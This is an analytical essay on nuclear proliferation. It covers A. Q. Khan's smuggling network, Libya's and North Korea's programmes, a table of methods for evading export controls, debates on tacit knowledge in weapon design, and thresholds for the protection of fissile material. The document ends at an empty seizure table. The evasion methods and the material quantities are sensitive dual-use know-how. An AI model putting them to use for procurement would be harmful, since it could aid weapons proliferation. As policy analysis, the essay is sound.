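The buyer was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, three industrial partners founded Urenco in 1971 to market enrichment from British, Dutch and German centrifuges. Khan went home with copies of centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistani agents bought from many of the same companies, often through intermediaries. When suppliers tightened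 the rules, the agents looked elsewhere or bought materials and machines from which Pakistani workshops could make the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s.

According to Stewart, the Carter administration focused almost entirely on a different route to the bomb, reprocessing plants, and put much of its effort into getting France to cancel the sale of one to Pakistan. France withdrew in 1978. This made plutonium harder for Pakistan to get, but the centrifuge purchases were already well under way, so the programme could still advance through enrichment.

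From the late 1980s Khan and his business partners sold what they had learned. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts, North Korea received some centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant. The network had engineers and suppliers in Europe, trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. The United Arab Emirates did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2007, and Malaysia not until 2010. The network therefore did much of its business where it needed no licence or could easily avoid needing one. Khan said on Pakistani television in 2004 that he had acted alone, but he later retracted this. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

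American and British intelligence eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 they traced centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory to a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner diverted the ship to Italy at the authorities' request, and officials there unloaded the containers. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programmes.

### What Libya had to show for its money

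Libya began dealing with Khan's network in 1997. It received 20 complete centrifuges of an old type and parts for about 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered 10,000 of a better model. It also received more than 1.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and, around 2001, documents for a nuclear weapon. Press reports traced them to the blueprints that China reportedly gave Pakistan. Estimates of what Libya paid start at about $100 million.

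Libya had enriched no uranium by the time inspectors arrived. The largest centrifuge cascade it had finished was a test unit of nine machines, which it had dismantled and moved for secrecy. Many of the parts were still in boxes, and the large order had arrived without rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that are the hardest part to make. Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the weapon design.

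On paper, Libya had obtained equipment, uranium and explicit knowledge at about the same time, so by the bottleneck test it probably still lacked skill or organisation. The physicist R. Scott Kemp interviewed technical directors of centrifuge programmes in nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he similarly attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, since a state still has to know how to run a research programme.

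Kemp is probably right about Libya's institutions, but other facts complicate the case. Libya never had a complete set of equipment, and it gave up only three years after placing the large order. It had also begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, seven months before the ship sailed into Italy, because it wanted to end its isolation. Nobody knows what Libya would have achieved with all the rotors and another ten years. The network seems to have thought that skill could be bought, since it trained Libyan technicians and planned a workshop where they would make replacement parts.

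The weapon design is the clearest part of the evidence. Pakistan had physicists and engineers who could work from the Chinese blueprints, but Libya could not tell whether its copy was any good. The design might have been useful to an experienced team, but it was almost worthless to Libya, at least until someone came to explain it.

Khan's network also exposed a legal gap. The treaty rules concerned governments, while many of the sellers were private companies in countries outside the NSG. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. It covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Governments must:

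- give no support to non-state actors trying to get these weapons;
- make it a crime for non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them, or to finance such attempts;
- account for and protect sensitive materials;
- control their borders, exports, transit traffic and re-exports, including by checking end users.

The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws without defining either word. A Security Council committee collects reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing. Still, after 2004 a trading centre could no longer treat export controls as a voluntary arrangement among rich countries. The NSG added its catch-all clause the same year. In 2003, the United States and several allies had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments help one another search suspicious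 cargo.

### North Korea built much of it at home

North Korea started with plutonium. The Soviet Union trained its scientists and supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea then built a larger reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986, using local uranium and a type of design that Britain had made public. Export controls could do little to stop a reactor built from domestic materials and published knowledge. Satellite images showed the construction, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

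For enrichment, North Korea relied more on foreigners. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of Khan's confession, wrote that Khan had supplied it with nearly two dozen centrifuges. North Korea also sought materials abroad, and in 2003 Western governments stopped a shipment of German aluminium tubes that they believed was for centrifuges. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant's size surprised them, although intelligence agencies had suspected enrichment for years. Soon afterwards, outside analysts concluded that North Korea could make most of the main centrifuge parts itself.

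The Security Council responded to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test with Resolution 1718, which banned sales of nuclear and missile goods to the country. The Council later widened the sanctions to cover much of North Korea's ordinary trade, and in 2009 it created a panel of experts to report on violations. These rules go much further than export licensing, and they target a government that is willing to be poor and isolated to keep its weapons.

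North Korea has continued to expand its nuclear program. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that Grossi, the IAEA's head, estimated in April that the country had "a few dozen" warheads. In June North Korea unveiled another plant, which South Korean authorities judged to be for enrichment. Foreign governments again learned some of the details because North Korea chose to show them.

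Theft now pays for part of this effort. Investigators found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. North Korea also uses cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials and arms, which avoids the banks that would normally notice such trades. The US State Department later put the full year's thefts above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

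North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers pass as Americans. US prosecutors said the scheme involved more than 300 companies and brought in about $17 million. Cases like this reduce the programme's income, but they hinder it much less directly than seizing a shipment of centrifuge parts would.

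The United Nations has lost much of its ability to monitor this trade. Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on North Korea sanctions, whose mandate ended on 30 April 2024. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, replaced it with the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's steering committee first met in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). Unlike the old panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts, the new team consists entirely of the United States and its partners. North Korea calls the team illegal, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. Security Council Report notes that some Council members do not give it the same authority as a UN body.

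Security Council Report lists two publications by the new team up to August 2026, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and the other on hacking and IT workers. Neither was mainly about nuclear purchasing. By late July, the Security Council still had not agreed on who should chair its North Korea sanctions committee for 2026.

The Council is also divided over Iran. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear agreement had lifted, including restrictions on nuclear supplies. Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force. Iran's stock of enriched uranium makes this dispute more urgent.

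### The answers to each kind of evasion

Most of the methods in these cases fall into a few types. Suppliers have developed a countermeasure to each, though some are much weaker than others.

| Way round the controls | Control that answered it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A front company hides the real buyer | End-use statements, checks on buyers and shared refusals | A new company has no record to check |
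| Goods pass through a third country | Transit and re-export controls under Resolution 1540 | Enforcement varies, and busy ports inspect little |
| The buyer orders goods just below the listed standard | The catch-all clause | Somebody has to suspect the buyer |
| The country makes controlled parts at home | The dual-use list, which covers some of the machines and materials needed | It does not reach equipment the country already owns or can make |
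| Another government helps | Safeguards as a condition of supply, limits on resale, sanctions | A government that wants to help can approve its own exports |

Investigators can use private sellers' invoices, shipping records and disgruntled employees as sources of evidence. AI tools that search trade data may help them, although buyers can use AI too. It is harder to stop a government from helping another country's nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) summarises an event at which the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who studies illicit trade, discussed both problems. It singles out states as especially worrying suppliers because they have money, experts and the power to undermine export controls themselves.

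### Do the controls work?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) makes the strongest case against relying on export controls. He argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. His evidence is the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and declassified American and British government studies. According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and several of the others could have done so.

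Kemp's explanation is that the manufacturing tools a centrifuge programme needs were state of the art in the 1950s, but this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry passed that level. If he is right, highly enriched uranium is scarce today largely because most governments do not want to make it. He would put more effort into reducing the threats and the desire for status that lead states to want nuclear weapons.

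The count of thirteen deserves some caution. It includes rich industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what Libya could do. A history of countries that built centrifuges also tends to leave out those that considered the difficulties and never began. The governments that suppliers worried about most after 1970 generally bought foreign designs or parts. They might have managed without them, but Pakistan and Libya evidently thought the purchases were worth a great deal of money and risk.

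According to a summary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Kemp accepts that controls make a country develop the technology itself and spend time dealing with faults, and that they can keep it from building high-performance machines. Lisa Langdon Koch gives this effect more weight in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). She argues that supply controls can hinder even determined governments by pushing them towards slower and less efficient ways of getting what they need.

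The years that export controls add to a weapons programme sometimes matter a great deal. War interrupted Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, and Libya's leaders gave theirs up for something they wanted more. Pakistan and North Korea used the extra time to finish. The controls are hard to evaluate because a delay stops a programme only if something else happens before the programme is complete. Historians also cannot know how Pakistan's programme would have gone if European companies had sold it everything it asked for.

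Other researchers have used statistics to look for the effect of foreign help. Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapon-usable material or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Matthew Fuhrmann argued that even ordinary civilian cooperation raises the risk, especially when the recipient later faces a military threat. Such cooperation trains people and builds up equipment, so a weapons programme looks easier to a worried government.

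*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) explains why such results may be fragile. Researchers have to decide when a secret programme began and ended, which is often unclear, and they rarely check whether other reasonable dates would change the findings. They also leave out influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power, or use poor substitutes for things they cannot measure. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so changing the treatment of one or two can change the results a lot. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help.

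Kroenig's finding seems to me the safer of the two, because help with enrichment gives a country something it directly needs.

Fuhrmann's broader claim has been more disputed. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that although civilian nuclear programmes give countries technical capacity, they also attract attention that makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and they leave countries with more to lose from sanctions. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, adds that offers of nuclear technology persuaded governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A supplier that refused all nuclear trade would lose that influence and still could not take back what foreign engineers already know.

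## What weapon builders need to know, and how much of it is written down

In 1964 an American weapons laboratory began an experiment to find out how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon using library material, which requires no export licence.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts tried to guess which country would be the fourth to build nuclear weapons. After France did so in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country". The laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to act as that country's bomb designers. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected those released about their work.

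David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They were to design a weapon that would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations if the country built a few. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified publications. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal when the physicists were on the right track.

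Livermore expected the job to take a year. It took almost three years and about three person-years of work, and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. James Frank, an experienced designer who edited the final report, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly comparable to Hiroshima. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. By their own account, they could have finished the easier one much sooner.

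The experiment is strong evidence that a government can design a basic nuclear weapon without stealing any secrets. But the physicists never handled fissile material, made a part or set off an explosion. They assumed that their country already had the laboratories and factories to produce five to ten weapons a year. The final report lists plutonium production as the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. The salaries of two or three physicists would have added very little to that.

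They were also unusually good physicists. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because Livermore chose its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A country with decent universities could probably find such people, but a terrorist group would have more trouble. Selden said decades later, though, that such a group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had plenty of resources.

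The Department of Energy still keeps most of the report secret, including the list of public books and articles that the physicists used. The department evidently thinks that knowing which sources matter would save a weapons designer a lot of work. So public information can still be hard to find, judge and put together.

### The Progressive case

American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government went to court and tried to use this rule to stop *The Progressive*, a radical magazine, from publishing the journalist Howard Morland's conjectures about how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the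 article soon afterwards.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, thinks the lawsuit backfired because it drew attention to Morland's conjectures and in effect confirmed some of them. Collecting information about the hydrogen bomb became something of a civil-liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed the subject in detail.

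A government has trouble keeping a secret that competent outsiders can partly work out, and by suing over a guess it suggests that the guess is a good one. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether it may suppress conclusions that a writer has drawn from public sources.

The article was also far from enough to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland could not test his conjectures, and a country has to be able to build an ordinary atomic bomb first.

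### What Los Alamos did not expect

Some physicists in the Manhattan Project thought that designing the bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner made an early version of the claim that only material matters. He advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought the rest would be obvious once the laboratory had enough plutonium.

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of them purified plutonium, which the planners had not originally intended to do there. But many worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated, according to an article in The Independent.

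This history is part of the evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can copy and store indefinitely, from tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as somebody practises it and trains a successor. If building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and every country stopped for long enough, some of that knowledge would disappear. They suggest that this might take two generations. The documents would survive, but a government that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it, and in that limited sense the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons.

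MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories to find out how much designers rely on tacit knowledge. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 percent of it. They needed experience to know when to trust the programs' predictions. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not.

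In the factories, too, no specification covered every detail, so workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part got a small nick or scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

These interviews should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case to say that only people with test experience could be trusted to look after the weapons. They had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads, where small changes can matter a great deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both points and quote the view that the physics of simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal than about building a first bomb.

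### Copying a bomb

Other countries' first bombs offer a better test. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the early programmes.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 |
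| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet designers decided that copying it would be safer than using their own ideas. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for the first weapons centre. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times more. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. His scientists had the most trouble with the engineering, and the government had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

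Britain had the people as well as the information. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs worked on the British bomb until his arrest in 1950. But the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, so Britain had to rebuild at home what its scientists had helped create in America. It also started by trying to copy the wartime bomb. According to Dennis, Britain had difficulty with the American practice of finishing the bomb's assembly in flight, which it worried was unsafe, and it ended up with a slightly different weapon.

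Both countries knew that a bomb was possible and had a description of one that worked, yet both took longer than the Americans had. They may have had to relearn a good deal for themselves. But they also had to build reactors and reprocessing plants to produce plutonium before they could finish a bomb, so the dates cannot show whether skill or material determined how long they took.

Britain had the experienced people but took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which is awkward for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Stalin gave his bomb enormous priority, and Britain had much less to spend. Experience may well have saved Britain time, but it evidently couldn't make up for these disadvantages.

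The Livermore laboratory's first bombs failed for reasons other than a shortage of material. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, with access to the documents at Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955. Dennis takes these failures as a sign that its designers lacked tacit knowledge. But the designers were deliberately trying something new, so the failures do not prove that they could not have copied an older bomb.

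MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against the strongest version of their argument. The one probable exception since they wrote is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Most outside analysts thought it had at least partly failed.

They also concede that a later government would know roughly how hard the task is, because others have done it, and that it could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and the conventional arms industry. They accept, too, that there may be simpler ways to make a crude weapon that works. "Uninvention" would therefore probably delay rearmament rather than make it impossible. A delay can still help disarmament, because governments worry about how quickly a rival could rearm. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge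 as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and supplies that keep a weapons complex running.

### Fogbank

The United States forgot how to make part of one of its own nuclear weapons. In the 2000s it was refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, engineers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee tried for several years to duplicate it without success.

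The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and helped delay the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which was responsible for the work, had kept few records of the original process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to the passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

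The agency denied that it had lost crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also disputed that the affair proved American expertise was fading. It blamed bad management, and the auditors found that the agency had failed to carry out its plan for this risk. But the two explanations are compatible. Better managers would have started relearning the process earlier, but they would still have had to relearn it because the knowledge was gone.

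Fogbank is an imperfect example of tacit knowledge, since "few records" suggests that some of what the engineers needed could have been written down. Knowledge that nobody records is also lost when staff leave. Organisations can prevent this fairly cheaply, but they don't always do so. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* describes a later audit that found poorly documented recipes for other specialised weapon materials.

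The United States did recover the process, but the gap of about 25 years delayed the work by at least a year, even though the country had money, specialised plants, old records and the rest of a working weapons industry. A country that had also lost its designers and factories would presumably take much longer. But Fogbank is for an advanced warhead, so the episode is weak evidence of how hard it is to make a crude device.

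### Why later programmes did worse

The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) found that countries that started later were slower to build the bomb, even though they could read much more and buy better equipment. In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, he calls this a puzzling slowdown in proliferation.

Hymans summarises the figures in a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. He counts seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, which agrees with the dates in the table above. Of the ten that began later, only those in South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took about seventeen years on average.

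Hymans blames the failures on management. In the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work and were motivated to make it succeed. Many later projects were in countries where a leader ruled through personal loyalty and few institutions could restrain him. Such leaders could easily overrule their experts and promote flatterers, and the more they wanted a bomb, the more they interfered. Money does not seem to explain the difference, because the countries that failed had higher average incomes when they started than the countries that succeeded.

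China succeeded even though Mao was not a ruler who left experts alone. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the bomb project, who put technical ability ahead of political reliability and called himself a servant of the experts. China tested its first bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which sent many of the country's leading scientists and engineers to work on farms and disrupted a similar project to build a nuclear submarine. Hymans thinks that with an ordinary manager, China might not have had a bomb until after the upheaval ended in 1976.

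Iraq had keen scientists after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but by one account Saddam Hussein's government gradually wore down their enthusiasm by dividing and bullying them. By the same account, the programme cost about a billion dollars, much less than the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate.

Iraq had a small amount of HEU, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it tried to turn this material into a single bomb within months, and made almost no progress. The attempt looks like an unusually direct case of a country having material but lacking skill, though it had only about five months before American bombing began and does not show what Iraq's engineers could have done with a few years.

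Poor management also makes it harder to use foreign help, as Libya's purchases from Khan suggest. Argentina had a different problem after the Second World War, when President Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, an island laboratory to develop controlled nuclear fusion. Perón publicly announced that Richter had succeeded, but it soon turned out that Richter had misread his own experiment. Argentine physicists could have judged his work, but Perón had sided with Richter against them.

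Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also looks to the state to explain the failures in Iraq and Libya. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), based partly on interviews with scientists and officials from both countries, she emphasises how little control their leaders had over the technical programmes they nominally commanded. She thinks Iraq came close to getting a bomb and Libya never did, largely because Muammar Qaddafi had left it with so few working institutions. Hymans is much more doubtful that Iraq came close. Both think organisation mattered, but Hymans blames leaders for interfering with their scientists rather than for failing to supervise them.

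The main rival explanation is that other countries made it harder to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the same year Hymans uses to divide his cases. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* lists pressures on Iran that include inspections, sanctions, sabotaged imports, the killing of scientists and a much smaller black market. Hymans replies that the controls were weak until the early 1990s, as Iraq's hidden programme showed, but the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s.

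This is a good argument against the view that inspectors stopped these programmes, but a weaker one against the view that controls slowed them down. A government that has to hide its work cannot openly hire specialists or ask a foreign laboratory for advice, and reputable companies may refuse to sell to it. Hymans himself says that Iraq came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers. A government that could buy openly from better companies would have less reason to deal with them.

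His count also treats every project that shut down without a bomb as a failure, whatever the reason. Libya gave up partly to end its isolation, and Iraq lost a war. Most of the later projects were in developing countries with weaker industries and less stable governments, so several possible causes changed at about the same time. Seventeen cases are too few to separate them, a problem Montgomery and Sagan found in other statistical work on proliferation. The detailed histories support Hymans better than the averages do. They suggest that Iraq and Libya wasted much of what they obtained because their projects were badly organised, and that controls limited what they could obtain.

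Hymans also argued in 2013 that bombing Iran's nuclear plants could backfire by persuading reluctant scientists to work wholeheartedly on a weapon. After two rounds of bombing, outsiders still can't tell whether Iran's scientists have reacted this way.

### Carrigan's case for watching who trains whom

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to other countries. The United States paid for programmes to give the scientists peaceful work. Alisa Carrigan, a researcher with a doctorate in war studies, argued in Physics Today in 2007 that governments were watching for the wrong people. The feared exodus to states seeking nuclear weapons had not happened, and most of the scientists who emigrated went to the West.

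She found that countries that build nuclear weapons almost always rely on their own citizens for significant work. They often send the first generation of specialists abroad to train, usually in civilian nuclear technology, and bring them home to teach others. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. While the United States was paying Russian scientists to stay in Russia, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

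Her best example of why training matters comes from Iran. Its engineers had everything they needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines went off balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, which left traces of sweat and skin. Someone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them to wear gloves.

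Carrigan wanted governments to take the spread of expertise as seriously as the spread of materials. She proposed extending export controls to more countries, applying them more carefully to technology and knowledge, and having IAEA members tell the agency who was going where to work or train. Her point about foreign recruits has some exceptions. German engineers helped Iraq, and according to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised skill.

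The Iranian physicist Ahmad Shariati thought her proposals would lead to something much worse, which he compared to apartheid, with some countries deciding what the rest may learn. In *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008), he pointed out that the need for gloves was tacit knowledge until Carrigan's article put it in print. Tacit knowledge can always be written down in this way, so a government trying to control it would also have to control books, conferences and the internet. The same reasoning would apply to chemistry, biology and even some mathematics.

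He also thinks such a system would fail, because people can produce knowledge for themselves as well as import it. The Iranians worked out the glove problem without any help. He sets out his alternative with three probabilities for a given country and date:

- *K*, the probability that the country knows how to build a nuclear weapon;
- *H*, the probability that it has one;
- *U*, the probability that it uses one.

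Foreign training may raise *K*, but *K* will rise anyway as science and technology advance. *H* and *U* depend heavily on tension between countries, so he would try to reduce that tension instead. He cites South Africa, which gave up its weapons after its conflicts eased.

Shariati is right that the line moves, as it did with PCR, but it still matters at any given time. Reading about gloves solves one problem, while an engineer with years in a centrifuge plant may know the answers to hundreds that nobody has thought to publish. Iran solved its problem, but it lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work. Governments can also try to reduce tensions while monitoring sensitive training. Carrigan asked for better information about that training, which falls well short of censorship.

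Hymans objects, more practically, that training abroad can also turn scientists against weapons. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, sent many young scientists to Western laboratories and later ordered a bomb. Many scientists and engineers, including several important members of the original nuclear team, found better careers in the West. Of those who stayed involved at home, the physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons, and two engineers went on to run safeguards at the IAEA. A. Q. Khan is a counterexample. Neither case shows which result is more common, but a general ban on foreign students would have kept out Supek as well as Khan.

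### Public information and scarce skill

The Nth Country physicists could find enough public information to design a bomb, but Soviet designers who had a description of a finished one still needed four years and a new industry to build it. Bombs can therefore be hard to build even when the information is public. Publishing more information could still do harm even if the skill is hard to acquire, though people often argue otherwise on both points.

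If the basic design information is public, governments gain little by suppressing another general account of how a bomb works and have a strong reason to guard fissile material. They may still have good reason to protect detailed engineering data, or a reliable guide to which public sources are right. If practical skill is scarce, a country will usually need years to build its first weapon even with good documents, so other governments have time to notice and respond. Scarce skill also gives them reason to pay attention to training and to experienced people who might sell advice.

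Documents are also more useful to people who already have some skill, which Libya lacked when it bought its weapon design. For the same reason, an AI model that could stand in for an experienced engineer would pose a different risk from one that explains published physics, and testing a model's ability to explain physics would be little guide to whether it could do the engineer's job.

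## Theft and smuggling of nuclear material

A terrorist group would need fissile material that a government had already made, because it cannot send a generation of students abroad to train or hide an enrichment plant for ten years while its engineers learn to run it. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call it "virtually inconceivable" that such a group could produce its own. They cite a US Defense Department estimate that production accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. The estimate has the same weakness as other arguments from the Manhattan Project's budget, but hardly anyone disputes Bunn and Wier's conclusion about terrorists.

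A government could give a group the material, but it would risk devastating retaliation if investigators traced the explosion back to it. Otherwise, the group would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. Nuclear power stations are a poor place to steal from, because their fresh fuel is low-enriched and their used fuel is heavy and intensely radioactive. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) makes this point while arguing for reactor exports. Bunn and Wier, who worry much more about terrorism, agree about the used fuel. They are more concerned about stocks of separated plutonium and HEU, including the HEU in research reactors. In 2004, 128 research reactors or associated sites worldwide each held at least 20 kilograms of HEU.

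The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material grades material by how much protection it needs. The top grade, Category I, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 5 kilograms of U-235, if the material has not been in a reactor. Lackner and Kara describe this as the material that could lead most directly to an improvised weapon. Category II starts above 500 grams of plutonium or 1 kilogram of U-235 in HEU, and Category III above 15 grams of either. Category I material must be kept behind a physical barrier with few entrances. Only people whom officials have vetted as trustworthy may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with response forces.

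These thresholds are well below the IAEA's significant quantities of 8 and 25 kilograms. Guards have to stop a thief long before he has enough for a bomb, since he might steal more later or combine what he took with material stolen by someone else.

### What the police have found

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers 1993 onwards, held 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency considers 359 of them likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, including frauds in which the sellers had no radioactive material. In another 1,120 cases, it cannot determine the intent. The other 3,147 are mostly incidents such as someone throwing out a radioactive source with scrap metal.

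Only about 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material, which includes natural uranium as well as plutonium. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Most of what people stole or lost was radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which a thief may want for their scrap value. Somebody could use such a source in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with ordinary explosives, but stolen cobalt or caesium cannot produce a nuclear explosion in any quantity.

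Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but Nuclear Engineering International attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. The IAEA (2025) considered three of the 147 incidents in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

Cases involving weapon-usable material are much rarer. The IAEA (2019) listed 12 trafficking incidents with HEU and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. It had earlier listed 18 through 2004 and 16 through 2005, so the totals depend partly on how the agency classifies cases. It also recorded 18 HEU incidents with no link to trafficking. Some involved contaminated scrap metal, which suggests carelessness more than crime.

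The table below lists some of the largest and best-known seizures, most of them from Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. The last column compares the amount of plutonium, or of U-235 in the uranium, with one significant quantity.

| Date | Country | Material | Share of a significant quantity |
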